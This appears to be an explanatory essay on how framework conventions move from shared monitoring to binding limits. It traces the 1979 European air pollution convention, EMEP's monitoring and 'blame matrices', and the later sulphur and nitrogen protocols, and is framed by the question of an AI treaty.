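# From Shared Monitoring to Binding Limits: Framework Conventions and the Prospects for AI

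## What a framework convention is and how it comes to bind

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves specific obligations to later agreements. Governments have used the form mainly for environmental problems. In the three best-known cases, the 1979 European convention on air pollution, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the 1992 climate convention, governments first agreed to study and report on a problem together, without binding limits on the pollution itself. Later treaties added limits in all three cases. Researchers have since proposed a framework convention for artificial intelligence, partly because governments seem unlikely to agree on detailed restrictions at the outset. The question for any such treaty is whether states that agree only to measure a problem together can later agree to limit it.

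Part of the answer lies in ordinary treaty law, which lets a government join the first step and stay out of the second.

### From signature to entry into force

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it can have almost any name. Conventions, protocols, charters and agreements are all treaties if the states that concluded them meant to create legal rights and duties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the title normally has no overriding legal effect. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. It is a different treaty from the ozone convention, which is also named after Vienna.

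Negotiators first agree on a text. In environmental talks they work mostly by consensus, which *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring 2007) places somewhere between unanimity and majority voting. A draft passes when nobody objects, so a government with no opinion counts as agreeing. Much of the work is removing objections one at a time, and disputed words stay in square brackets until someone gives way.

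Governments then sign the treaty. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind the state to the terms. It shows that the government is willing to continue, and in the meantime the state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which is a separate formal act. Between signing and ratifying, the government has time to win approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

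A state that has ratified a treaty may not be bound by it yet, because a treaty binds its parties only from the date it enters into force. A treaty with many members usually requires a set number of ratifications before that date. Some treaties also add a waiting period or require ratification by a certain category of states. If the text has no rule, the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound.

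Suppose sixty states sign a treaty that enters into force ninety days after the twentieth ratification. If that ratification arrives on 1 March, the treaty enters into force on 30 May for the twenty states that have ratified it, which are now its parties. The other forty signatories still owe only the interim duty. A state that ratifies the following year takes on the obligations from that point, and nothing changes for the other states.

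Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties says that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented, and article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. A treaty rule can also come to bind states that have not joined if states accept it as customary law, but a numerical limit with its own timetable is unlikely to gain that acceptance.

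These rules matter for framework conventions because a protocol, the later treaty that adds specific obligations, is legally a separate treaty. Governments must sign it, ratify it and bring it into force separately. A state that joins the convention but not the protocol has the convention's general duties but is not bound by the protocol's limits. In its dealings with states that joined both, only the convention applies. The United States, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol to the climate convention but did not ratify it, as the legal research centre ICLRC (2024) records. The protocol therefore put no binding limit on American emissions.

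### The two-step method

The 1969 rules contain no special category for framework conventions because governments wrote them before the technique was established. In the standard legal account, *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* (2009), Matz-Lück finds no legal definition or fixed model, only shared characteristics. Parties agree on a general treaty that sets out aims, broad commitments and a general system of governance. They put detailed rules and specific targets in protocols, which they may adopt later or at the same time.

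The legal researchers Villalobos and Maas draw on this account in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, where they define framework conventions as generally multilateral, law-making treaties that set up a two-step process. The first treaty leaves some obligations and means of implementation open, and protocols then specify them. Multilateral treaties have more than two parties, often with the hope of attracting every state, though some framework conventions are regional. "Law-making" means that each party must meet its obligations whatever the others do, so a government cannot stop reporting its emissions merely because its neighbour has stopped.

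Under a framework convention, a protocol is a treaty that adds specific obligations and binds only the states that join it. Villalobos and Maas point out that a state must usually be a party to the convention before it can join the protocol. A limit in such a protocol therefore applies only to states that have consented to both treaties. The word is also used more broadly in diplomacy. The United Nations guide lists six kinds of instrument called protocols, including a bare record of what negotiators understood one another to mean.

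A framework convention normally has at least three kinds of clause. The first sets out aims for the convention and for anything governments may later build on it.

Clauses of the second kind lay down general duties. They typically oblige parties to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies and strategies, alone or together. These duties are vague, but they bind from the day the convention enters into force, before any protocol exists. They usually set only a minimum, so a government can comply by doing no more than that, or go well beyond it at home.

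The third kind creates institutions. The most important is the conference of the parties, the regular meeting at which a treaty's members review it and take decisions (some treaties use another name). A secretariat handles the administration between meetings. Gehring traces these bodies to the failure of earlier conservation treaties that lacked them, such as a 1940 convention on nature protection in the Western Hemisphere and a 1968 African one. Lawyers came to call these "sleeping treaties". Without a regular meeting, somebody had to organise a new diplomatic conference whenever the facts changed, and the cost of organising it was enough of a reason to leave things as they were.

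None of these clauses is unique to framework conventions, as Villalobos and Maas acknowledge. Many detailed treaties also have aims and a secretariat. Framework conventions differ in how much their drafters leave unsettled on purpose. Gehring describes them with a term from economics, the "incomplete contract", in which the parties deliberately leave some matters to later decisions and agree on how they will make them.

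The alternative to a framework convention is a single detailed treaty, or a series of unconnected ones, which Matz-Lück calls the "piecemeal" approach. Governments pick one part of a larger problem, regulate it as it stands at the time, and set up no process for further agreements. Such a treaty can impose real restrictions as soon as it enters into force, and it can include strong procedures for checking compliance. But it is hard to update as the problem changes. Amending a treaty with many members is slow, and an amendment does not bind a party that refuses to accept it, so a poor rule adopted in haste can last for decades.

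The framework approach postpones the hard decisions until governments know more, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. Villalobos and Maas repeat Matz-Lück's warning that if states have to settle for a framework, they are probably already deadlocked, and the deadlock will still be there when they turn to the protocol. Matz-Lück also rejects the common idea that the form is inherently easier or more flexible, since conventions and protocols are subject to the same law of treaties as any other treaty. The delay between a convention's entry into force and that of its first protocol varies greatly. It was about four months for the ozone convention and eleven years for the climate convention.

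Some treaties, called hybrids, combine the two approaches. They regulate in detail the matters on which states already agree and leave the disputed ones to protocols. The usual example is the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which contained detailed obligations on moving waste across borders from the start but left who pays when a shipment causes damage to a protocol that governments adopted ten years later. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid for AI. Hybrids show that treaty law does not require governments to begin with measurement alone. Governments do so when that is all they can agree on, or when they think they know too little to do more.

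### Reporting, monitoring and verification

Reporting, monitoring and verification are separate activities, though people often call all three "measurement". Reporting is a party's own account of its emissions, production or conduct. Monitoring is measurement that does not depend only on what the measured party says. Verification is checking whether a party is meeting a specific obligation.

A street with a water shortage shows how reporting and monitoring differ. Twenty households share one supply pipe, and the town asks each to record and report its daily use. Each reports 300 litres, or 6,000 litres for the street. The town also monitors the street's total use with a meter on the shared pipe, which registers 9,000 litres a day. This reveals a gap of 3,000 litres that the reports alone would not have shown. It does not show which household is responsible or whether anyone lied. One family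 may have misread its own meter, or the pipe may leak.

Now suppose the town sets a cap of 350 litres per household. An inspector who reads the meter inside each house and compares it with the cap is carrying out verification. The inspector needs a rule precise enough to check and access to each household, neither of which the town had before. Governments find access especially hard to grant, since the equivalent of a house may be a factory, a power station or a military site.

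Verification can exist without a cap. If the town requires households to report their water use by the first of the month, an official can check whether they have done so. The check covers only the duty to report, so a household that uses 2,000 litres a day passes if its report is accurate and on time.

A framework convention is fully binding in law, and a party that fails to send in a required report has broken it. Yet many framework conventions contain no binding limit, meaning a legal duty to keep a measured quantity or activity below a stated level, or to stop it. Under such a treaty, a party whose emissions double may not have clearly breached anything. Other parties could argue that it has neglected its general duty to take measures, but that would be hard to prove without a figure in the text.

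According to Gehring, the three main conventions took this shape because governments disagreed about stronger commitments. The parties to the 1979 air pollution convention still disagreed about meaningful cuts, so they settled for duties to cooperate, report and share information. In 1985 governments could not agree on firm obligations to reduce emissions of ozone-depleting substances. In 1992 disagreement kept the climate convention from including a clause that would have committed parties to stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions. On this account, governments started with measurement because they could not agree on limits, not as a deliberate strategy.

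### Two claims about measurement

The hope that measurement leads to limits contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that shared measurement came before binding limits. We can settle this by comparing dates, if we choose the right ones. Scientists may have measured a pollutant across borders for years before any treaty mentioned it, and some governments may have restricted it at home before making any international agreement. Governments can also adopt a limit years before it binds them.

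The other claim is that measurement helped cause the limits. Gehring offers reasons to expect this. A framework convention settles in advance who will negotiate, on what problem and by what procedure, so a later protocol can be short. The convention also keeps up pressure on reluctant governments. They have to compile figures on their own emissions, attend regular meetings where other states ask them to do more, and respond to scientific findings that all the parties have assessed together. Domestic campaigners can use the emissions figures too. Gehring thinks this pressure is easier to organise inside a standing institution than at a one-off conference.

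Others doubt that treaties grow in this way. Gehring cites two critical works: an article by George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, whose subtitle asks whether the model is a "triumph of hope or experience", and a book by Lawrence Susskind, who called the convention-and-protocol approach "fundamentally flawed". Even when limits follow measurement, the measurement may not have caused them. Governments that care enough about a problem to pay for measuring it might have accepted limits anyway. Cheaper substitutes, public alarm or pressure from a powerful neighbour could also explain why a government changed its mind.

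Showing that measurement helped bring about limits would take more than a sequence of dates. It would take evidence that, for example, a government changed its position after seeing the measurements, or that negotiators could not have calculated a protocol's limits without them. Measurement could also play a more modest role by exposing cheating. A government may be convinced that a pollutant is harmful but still refuse a limit because it expects others to cheat, and monitoring can remove that objection.

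## The European acid rain monitoring network and the 1979 air pollution convention

Scientists had been measuring the chemistry of European rain for more than thirty years when governments signed the 1979 convention. The Swedish researcher Hans Egnér began a network of sampling stations in 1947, and other European countries joined in the 1950s. Tørseth, Aas and colleagues (2012), in *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*, explain that the stations served agriculture by measuring the nutrients that reached farmland from the air. The samples also showed how acidic the rain was, and at many stations its acidity was rising.

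Another Swedish scientist, Svante Odén, worked out a cause from these records. Burning coal and oil gives off sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air. Odén argued that the wind was carrying sulphur to Scandinavia from distant sources, and that the acid rain threatened ecosystems there. He published his warning in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* on 24 October 1967. It gave a possible explanation for the decline of salmon in Norwegian rivers, which Norwegians had noticed for decades.

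Within weeks, the Swedish government took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly Western industrial countries. At a symposium fifty years later, veterans of the period recalled that most members of the OECD's air pollution committee had seen sulphur dioxide as a local nuisance that taller chimneys would fix (Grennfelt, 2018, *Acid Rain*). By their account, the Swedish delegate Göran Persson thought he was losing the argument until he reminded the committee that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. The committee then agreed that acid rain was worth investigating.

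Eleven Western European countries began a joint study in 1972, coordinated by the Norwegian Institute for Air Research. They surveyed sulphur emissions, sampled air and rain at ground stations and air from aircraft, and used computers to model how wind carried the sulphur. The first results, in September 1973, already pointed to long-range transport, so the countries extended the measurements to March 1975 to cover another winter. The final report, in 1977, concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. Some governments still doubted how large the effect was, but it had become hard to argue that acid rain was a local problem.

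### East–West diplomacy

No Soviet bloc countries took part in the OECD study, although air pollution crossed the Iron Curtain. To cover the whole continent, governments turned to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members included both blocs, the United States and Canada. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security and cooperation, the two sides had called for a joint programme to monitor air pollutants carried over long distances, starting with sulphur dioxide. This became the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP). Its governing body first met on 31 August 1977, and measurements began that October, two years before the 1979 convention.

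The convention owed a good deal to the Cold War. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects accounts from officials who took part. One of them, the Soviet environment official Valentin Sokolovsky, recalls that the Soviet Union proposed a series of high-level European conferences in 1976, including one on the environment, and that several Western governments dismissed the idea as propaganda. Soviet experts then looked for an environmental subject that could win Western support, and chose acid rain because the Nordic countries already cared about it. When Norway's environment minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, visited the Soviet Union in early 1978, the two governments agreed that Norway would propose a convention and bring in the other Nordic countries, while the Soviet Union would deal with its allies.

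British delegates openly doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Norway and Sweden answered with figures showing that several times more sulphur dioxide fell on their territory than they emitted. EMEP's preliminary results at the end of 1978 supported the two countries' position and, according to Sokolovsky, left the British delegation cornered. West Germany and France argued instead that few countries considered the problem urgent.

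If Sokolovsky is right, measurements removed a government's stated reason for resisting an agreement. But he had a stake in the story, and his chronology is doubtful. He says the Green party attacked the West German government in parliament over dying forests during these talks. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate writing in the same book, dates the forest alarm to 1982 and notes that the Greens still had no federal representation then.

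The Swedish negotiator Lars Björkbom gives a less flattering account. By the late 1970s, East–West talks on arms and human rights had stalled, and both blocs wanted to keep talking about something. Air pollution seemed unlikely to upset the balance between them. Björkbom thinks few governments had pressing environmental aims, and that a large majority in both blocs made sure the treaty would require little.

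The response to the Nordic proposals supports Björkbom's view. The Nordic countries asked for concrete emission cuts, and most Western governments refused. According to Willem Kakebeeke, a member of the Dutch delegation, these governments did not believe that the Eastern side would carry out its share. Opponents also kept out a clause providing for future protocols. By then, the OECD had published its findings and EMEP's first results were available. The measurements had weakened the case for doing nothing, but the main emitters still would not accept a limit.

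### What the convention required

Thirty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the convention in Geneva in November 1979, and it entered into force on 16 March 1983. Under article 2, which contains the main duty, parties "shall endeavour to limit" air pollution and, "as far as possible", gradually reduce and prevent it (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, 1983). Under this wording, a government that tries to limit its pollution but fails has arguably complied.

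The more definite duties concern information and research. Parties must exchange information on their policies and review them (article 4), and consult when a country affected by pollution asks (article 5). They must cooperate on research into control technology, measuring instruments, transport models and the effects of sulphur on health and nature (article 7). Article 8 lists the data they are to exchange, beginning with sulphur dioxide emissions. In article 9, the parties stress the need to carry out and develop EMEP. Article 10 sets up an Executive Body, this treaty's conference of the parties, which meets at least once a year.

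None of these articles sets a tonnage, a percentage or a deadline for reducing emissions. The treaty's numbers are procedural, such as the twenty-four ratifications needed for entry into force. Article 6 comes closest to a rule for polluters. It calls for the "best available technology", but only where this is "economically feasible", and it leaves each government to judge what that means. The treaty has no clause on protocols and does not use the word, although it is the best-known early example of the convention-and-protocol method.

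The 1979 convention committed governments to finding out more about acid rain, but a government that denied responsibility for Scandinavia's dead lakes could sign it without changing its position. A footnote to article 8 states that the convention contains no rule on state liability for damage. Article 1 defines long-range pollution as pollution from so far away that one generally cannot distinguish the contribution of individual sources, which made it difficult to use the treaty against a particular power station. Each country also kept jurisdiction over the monitoring stations on its territory.

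For the Soviet Union, the difficulty was secrecy. EMEP's calculations needed emissions for each square of a map grid, and these figures would have revealed where Soviet industry was. Soviet negotiators instead offered national totals and calculated flows of sulphur across the country's western border. At a meeting in Oslo in November 1978, they described a plan to divide the border into 150-kilometre segments and calculate the flow across each one at least every six hours. The drafters accommodated this in articles 8 and 9, which allow a party to supply either emissions by grid square or flows across its borders.

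The compromise kept the Soviet Union involved but made some of the data harder to check. A centre in Moscow calculated the flows from emission figures that other governments could not see. Article 9 called for periodic review of the models, so outsiders could examine the method but not all of its inputs. Much of this was still reporting, in the sense used earlier, even though it came from a monitoring programme.

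### How EMEP works

EMEP describes its work as collecting emission data, measuring the quality of air and rain, and modelling how pollutants travel and where they land. The modelling depends on the emission data, which it uses as its starting point.

Those figures come from national emission inventories. Few countries measure the sulphur leaving every chimney, so officials multiply the amount of each activity by an emission factor. If a country's power stations burn 2 million tonnes of coal in a year, and each tonne releases 0.015 tonnes of sulphur, the inventory records 30,000 tonnes. Officials repeat this for refineries, factories, home heating and other sources, add up the results, and divide the total among the squares of the map grid. In EMEP's early decades each square was 150 kilometres wide.

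EMEP's monitoring stations collect daily samples of air and rain. They are located away from cities and factories so that local emissions don't mask pollution from abroad. EMEP had 46 stations in 14 countries in its first phase, from 1978 to 1980, and about 100 by the mid-1990s. National laboratories analyse the samples. The coordinating centre in Norway checks the laboratories each year by sending them all test samples and comparing their results.

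The model then uses the weather to connect the emissions to the stations. *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (Di Primio, 1996) describes the version that the western modelling centre in Oslo used. Four times a day, the computer used actual weather data to trace the air arriving at each grid point back along its path over the previous 96 hours. It then followed the air forward as it picked up sulphur from each square it crossed. Some of the sulphur changed chemically on the way, and some fell in rain or settled directly on the ground.

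The equations in this model are linear, which means that contributions from different countries simply add up. The computer can therefore track each country's sulphur separately and calculate how much of it lands where. For any country j:

Dⱼ = Σᵢ (aᵢⱼ × Eᵢ) + Bⱼ

Here Dⱼ is the total sulphur deposition in country j, Eᵢ is the amount of sulphur country i emits, and aᵢⱼ is the share of those emissions that lands in j. The sum runs over all the emitting countries, including j itself. Bⱼ is the background deposition, which the model cannot assign to any of them. The shares depend on the wind and rain, so they change from year to year.

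Suppose Country A emits 1,000 units of sulphur a year, of which 30 per cent falls at home and 10 per cent in Country B. Country B emits 100 units, of which 40 per cent falls at home and 5 per cent in A. The rest falls outside both countries. Background deposition is 20 units in A and 10 in B.

| Where the sulphur falls | From A | From B | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 300 | 5 | 20 | 325 |
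| Country B | 100 | 40 | 10 | 150 |

Two-thirds of the sulphur falling on B comes from A. If B eliminated its own sulphur emissions, its deposition would drop by 40 units. If A cut its emissions by 30 per cent, B's deposition would drop by 30 units. A has much less to gain from a bargain, since B accounts for only 5 of the 325 units that fall on A.

EMEP produces a table like this for the whole continent, and Grennfelt reports that symposium veterans called such tables "blame matrices". The one for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reprint, shows the same imbalance between Britain and Norway. British sources emitted 582,500 tonnes of sulphur, of which 13,300 tonnes (2.3 per cent) fell on Norway, while the amount of Norwegian sulphur that fell on Britain rounds to zero. Norway's total emissions were slightly lower than the amount it received from Britain, at 13,100 tonnes, and only 3,700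 tonnes of that fell at home. Britain contributed 18 per cent of the 74,300 tonnes that fell on Norway, and Norway itself contributed 5 per cent.

The table is calculated by a model, so its value depends on how well the model matches what the stations record. Di Primio recounts an early comparison that used two-year averages from 40 stations between 1978 and 1980. The average for sulphur dioxide was 4.77 micrograms of sulphur per cubic metre of air in the observations and 4.73 in the model. Individual stations matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.82 for sulphur dioxide and 0.70 for sulphate in rain. The researchers had excluded stations with too few days of data and two at high altitude. Many governments initially had reservations about the tables but came to accept them as a fair measure of who was polluting whom.

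### The first protocol

Each country paid for its own stations and laboratories. The shared work took place at three international centres, two in Norway and one in Moscow, which relied on money from the United Nations Environment Programme and voluntary contributions from governments. According to the protocol text in UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), these two sources had never fully paid for the work plan, and the UN programme's funding was due to end in 1984.

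The parties responded in September 1984 with the convention's first protocol. It requires each of its parties within EMEP's area to pay a yearly contribution, with shares based on the scale the United Nations uses for its budget. The United States and Canada lie outside the area, so their payments are voluntary. The compulsory contributions are modest, totaling about 2.1 million dollars for 2004. Germany's share was the largest, at 487,520 dollars, and Norway's was 32,240.

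So the first specific obligation that governments added to the convention was a duty to pay for measurement, with no limits on pollution. The protocol needed at least nineteen ratifications from within EMEP's area, by parties whose combined share of the UN scale exceeded 40 per cent, and it entered into force only in January 1988. By then a protocol limiting sulphur emissions, adopted in July 1985, had been in force for several months.

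### Checking national figures

Once governments had accepted limits, EMEP's data might also show whether they were complying. Di Primio, writing for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, asked in 1996 whether the data were good enough for that. He found that EMEP could detect some problems but could not verify a national emission figure.

The easiest problem to detect was missing data. Of the twenty European parties to the 1985 sulphur protocol, only ten had reported their emissions for every year from 1980 to 1993. Most of the gaps came before 1985, when no protocol yet required the figures, and modellers had to fill them with their own estimates. Governments also kept revising their figures for past years, sometimes heavily, especially in Eastern Europe. Di Primio saw no serious reason to suspect deceit and attributed most of the unevenness to countries lacking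 the means to collect better data.

EMEP could also test whether a reported decline was real, at least over a large area and a long period. Between 1979 and 1988, sulphur dioxide in the air fell by at least 20 to 40 per cent at stations in Britain and France and by 10 to 40 per cent in southern Scandinavia, where reported emission cuts should have shown up. Researchers could also get some idea of where the sulphur came from without using the inventories, by sorting each day's samples by wind direction. The highest concentrations generally came from the direction of the largest sources. Tørseth and colleagues later found that sulphur in European air and rain fell by 70 to 90 per cent between 1980 and 2009, in line with what governments had reported. The stations would have recorded a much smaller fall if governments had invented most of their reductions.

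A single country's figure for a single year was harder to check. Di Primio put the uncertainty in emission estimates at 10 per cent or more. Suppose a government has promised to cut its emissions from 1,000 units to 700, and reports 700 when the true figure is 750. It has fallen short by a sixth of the promised cut, but the true figure is only 7 per cent above the reported one, a difference within the uncertainty of the estimates.

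The stations' measurements could not settle the question either. Year-to-year differences in weather changed the measured concentrations at least as much as the reported emission cuts did. When several types of air sampler ran side by side at a West German station in 1985 and 1986, their results differed systematically by up to 20 per cent. Stations were also sparse in Eastern and Southern Europe. And because the model used the governments' own emission figures, a mismatch between model and measurement could mean false figures, a faulty instrument or a flaw in the model. For example, the model's 1989 values for nitrogen dioxide, another cause of acid rain, were too low by a factor of 1.7, and researchers had to make further comparisons to look for the reason.

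Di Primio thought a common method for compiling inventories was well worth having because it made countries comparable, but even a perfectly consistent inventory could be untrue. Certainty about a national emissions total would have required measuring every source continuously. Short of that, an international agency could have audited the underlying data and inspected sites, but EMEP had no power to do either. Its centres were national institutes, its stations belonged to governments, and in the early years its experts had trouble getting permission even to visit some stations in the Eastern bloc.

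By 1996 nobody had used EMEP to verify compliance. Di Primio asked a senior official why governments had taken so long to discuss compliance openly despite years of building up the monitoring. The official replied that a frank discussion had needed a favourable political situation, which came only with the end of the Cold War.

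## The European protocols that limited sulphur and nitrogen emissions

The Executive Body of the 1979 convention first met in June 1983, less than three months after the convention came into force. Finland, Norway and Sweden again asked for the emission cuts that other governments had kept out of the treaty, proposing that each party reduce its sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. The parties could not agree on any figure at the meeting, but two years later governments signed a protocol that set the 30 per cent target. They have since adopted three more protocols that limit sulphur or nitrogen emissions, and have amended the last of them.

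| Agreement | Limit | Base year | Deadline | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1985 | Sulphur: at least 30% less in every country | 1980 | 1993 | Britain, Poland, United States |
| Sofia 1988 | Nitrogen oxides: no increase | 1987, or an earlier year | End of 1994 | None of the largest emitters |
| Oslo 1994 | Sulphur: a different cut for each country | 1980 | 2000, 2005 and 2010 | United States |
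| Gothenburg 1999 | Sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds: national ceilings in tonnes | 1990, for comparison | 2010 | Russia, Ukraine |
| Gothenburg as amended in 2012 | The same pollutants and fine particles: national percentage cuts | 2005 | 2020 | Russia and several other former Soviet states |

Nitrogen oxides come mainly from engines and furnaces, ammonia from manure and fertiliser, and volatile organic compounds from solvents and fuels. The convention's other protocols fund EMEP or cover heavy metals, long-lasting toxic chemicals, or volatile organic compounds alone.

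### West Germany's forests and the 30 per cent cut

In the late 1970s West Germany had been one of the governments resisting any commitment. The damaged lakes were in Scandinavia, and the West German delegate Dieter Jost admits in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that most of Europe thought saving Scandinavian fish would cost too much.

In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur from the air was threatening Europe's forests. In long-term experiments in the Solling hills, he had found that acid deposition had changed the soil and was releasing aluminium from it. The press spread his warning, with photographs of dying trees from the borderlands of Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, *Acid rain and air pollution*, 2019). Germans called the damage *Waldsterben*, the death of the forests. In autumn 1982 a West German government report put the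 damaged area at 560,000 hectares, or 7.8 per cent of the country's forest (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

The West German government changed its policy that year, just before a ministerial conference on acidification in Stockholm, where it presented its new position. It also had a practical way to cut emissions, because German engineers had developed equipment that removes sulphur from a power station's exhaust gas, and Japanese firms had improved it. Once West Germany had decided to clean up its own power stations, it had a strong reason to want its neighbours to do the same, because some of the sulphur falling on its forests came from abroad.

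EMEP's results had been available since 1978 but had not changed the government's position. They showed where sulphur went, whereas the government changed its mind because of what sulphur seemed to be doing to German trees. Jost thinks that articles in news magazines did more to rouse the public than all the scientific publications on forest damage, although the journalists drew on years of published research. Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms "often exaggerated". Surveys found trees with thinning crowns, but researchers had difficulty establishing that acid deposition was the cause, or the only one.

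With West Germany on their side, the Nordic countries began to collect commitments outside the formal negotiations. In March 1984 ministers from Canada and nine West European countries, known as the "30% Club", met in Ottawa and promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. West Germany then invited all the convention's members to a conference in Munich that June, where the Soviet Union and its allies gave the target general support.

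EMEP had little influence on the 30 per cent figure. Jost recalls that officials in Munich were satisfied with it after a very simple calculation that took one afternoon and evening. Desulphurisation equipment removes 80 to 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust. Fitting it to every station that burned coal or high-sulphur oil would cut total national emissions by about 30 per cent in most countries, and a continuing shift to cleaner fuels would cut them further. Nobody had worked out how much sulphur pollution had to fall to protect the lakes and forests. Britain and the United States objected that the target had no scientific justification, and the Swedish negotiator Lars Björkbom, who wanted the cut, concedes that they were correct.

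The Soviet Union could accept the figure with little extra effort because it was already replacing coal and oil with natural gas. According to Valentin Sokolovsky, its plans for 1980 to 1993 would reduce sulphur dioxide emissions in the European part of the country by at least 43 per cent. Björkbom suspects that the Soviet Union also hoped its position on acid rain would appeal to the many West Germans who opposed the new nuclear missiles that the United States was preparing to station in their country. He more or less admits that this is a guess, because nobody has revealed what the major powers told each other in Munich.

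The Helsinki Protocol followed in July 1985. A party could meet the target by cutting either its total emissions or, as the Soviet Union preferred, the amount that crossed its borders. Accounts in Sliggers and Kakebeeke differ on whether 19 or 21 countries signed. Britain, which had tried to introduce an alternative text during the negotiations, did not join. The protocol entered into force on 2 September 1987.

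### Nitrogen oxides and the idea of a critical load

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control, since they come from millions of vehicles as well as from power stations. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 only required each party to keep its emissions at or below the 1987 level after 1994. The United States, which had refused the sulphur protocol, joined this one, and so did Britain. Twelve countries signed a separate declaration promising a 30 per cent cut.

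Even a freeze on nitrogen emissions may have been hard to meet. Jost (2004) says that every party met it without delay, but Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, lists nitrogen oxides among the pollutants that some states have struggled to control, and attributes this to road and water transport. Byrne's assessment also covers the later nitrogen limits, so both accounts may be right.

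By this time officials were looking for an alternative to equal percentage cuts. A flat cut requires the same percentage reduction from a country with robust soils and expensive options for reducing emissions as from one whose emissions fall on vulnerable lakes and are cheap to reduce. A second round would have been costly and, in much of Europe, would have done little good.

The alternative was to base limits on the damage that emissions cause. A critical load is the highest deposition of a pollutant at which scientists expect no long-term harm to an ecosystem. It depends mostly on the ground, because some soils neutralise a good deal of acid before it reaches roots or streams, while the thin soils of Norway, Sweden and Finland neutralise very little. The same amount of sulphur can therefore be harmless in one place and kill fish in another.

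A Nordic working group published estimates of critical loads in 1986, and a workshop at Skokloster in Sweden refined them two years later. Sliggers and Kakebeeke's contributors recall that hardly anyone believed in the idea when the convention's committee on pollution effects first discussed it in 1987. When governments met in Sofia the next year, some delegations called it unrealistic for Western Europe and preferred rules based on the best available technology. To satisfy these delegations, the parties named their planned working group on critical loads the Working Group on Abatement Strategies instead. They still decided to base the next round of negotiations on critical loads, and asked every party to map its own.

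A centre in the Netherlands coordinated the maps. Each square of the EMEP grid contains many lakes and patches of forest with different critical loads, but the maps used a single value for each square. The mapmakers ranked the ecosystems in a square from most to least sensitive and chose a load low enough to protect nearly all of them. The loads on one of the first maps, in 1991, were set to protect 99 per cent of forest soils, and those on later maps to protect 95 per cent of ecosystems. Fourteen countries had appointed national centres by 1991. For the other countries, the Dutch centre calculated values from general data on soils, forests and weather.

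Johannessen (2009), in *Clean air policy under the UNECE Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution*, writes that the results were acceptable to governments because so many scientists across Europe had taken part. Protecting the same percentage of ecosystems in every grid square also gave negotiators a new idea of fairness, in which countries would receive equal protection instead of making equal cuts.

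### The RAINS model and the gap closure rule

Negotiators used a computer model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) to convert critical loads, which are limits for places, into the limits for countries that a treaty needs. Researchers had been developing the model since 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain worked together.

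RAINS combines three sets of figures. For each country there is a cost curve, which shows how much sulphur the country could remove and at what price, starting with the cheapest measures. EMEP's tables supply the share of each country's emissions that lands in each square of the map. The critical load maps show how much each square can tolerate. The model then searches for the cheapest set of national emissions that keeps deposition in every square at or below a chosen target:

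minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σᵢ (aᵢⱼ × Eᵢ) + Bⱼ ≤ Tⱼ for every square j

Here Cᵢ(Eᵢ) is the cost to country i of cutting its emissions to Eᵢ, and Tⱼ is the target for square j. The left side of the condition is EMEP's deposition formula, applied to squares instead of countries.

Early runs of the model showed that no feasible set of controls would meet the obvious target, the critical load itself, everywhere in Europe. The working group then invited each government to set a "target load" for its own territory, taking costs and politics into account. But some governments never submitted one, there were no agreed guidelines, and a government that chose a strict target could impose large costs on the countries upwind. The working group gave up on the idea in 1992.

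Norway had suggested something simpler, which was to reduce the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere. Negotiators called this "gap closure" and settled on 60 per cent. In symbols, with Dⱼ as the current deposition and Lⱼ as the critical load:

Tⱼ = Dⱼ − 0.6 × (Dⱼ − Lⱼ)

Suppose that 30 tonnes of sulphur a year fall on a square whose critical load is 10 tonnes. The gap is 20 tonnes, and closing 60 per cent of it means cutting deposition by 12 tonnes, to a target of 18. A neighbouring square with the same critical load but only 12 tonnes of deposition gets a target of 10.8. Both squares remain above their critical loads, so some damage continues. The rule closes the same fraction of the gap in every overloaded square, and governments can close the rest later.

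To see what this means for countries, suppose that all 30 tonnes on the first square come from Countries A and B, which emit 100 tonnes each. A is closer, and 20 per cent of its sulphur lands there, compared with 10 per cent of B's. Removing a tonne of emissions costs 200 euros in A and 80 euros in B, and B can remove at most 80 tonnes. Here are two ways to reach the target of 18:

| | Cut in A | Cut in B | Deposition | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
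|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 40 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 18 tonnes | €8,000 | €3,200 | €11,200 |
| Least cost | 20 tonnes | 80 tonnes | 18 tonnes | €4,000 | €6,400 | €10,400 |

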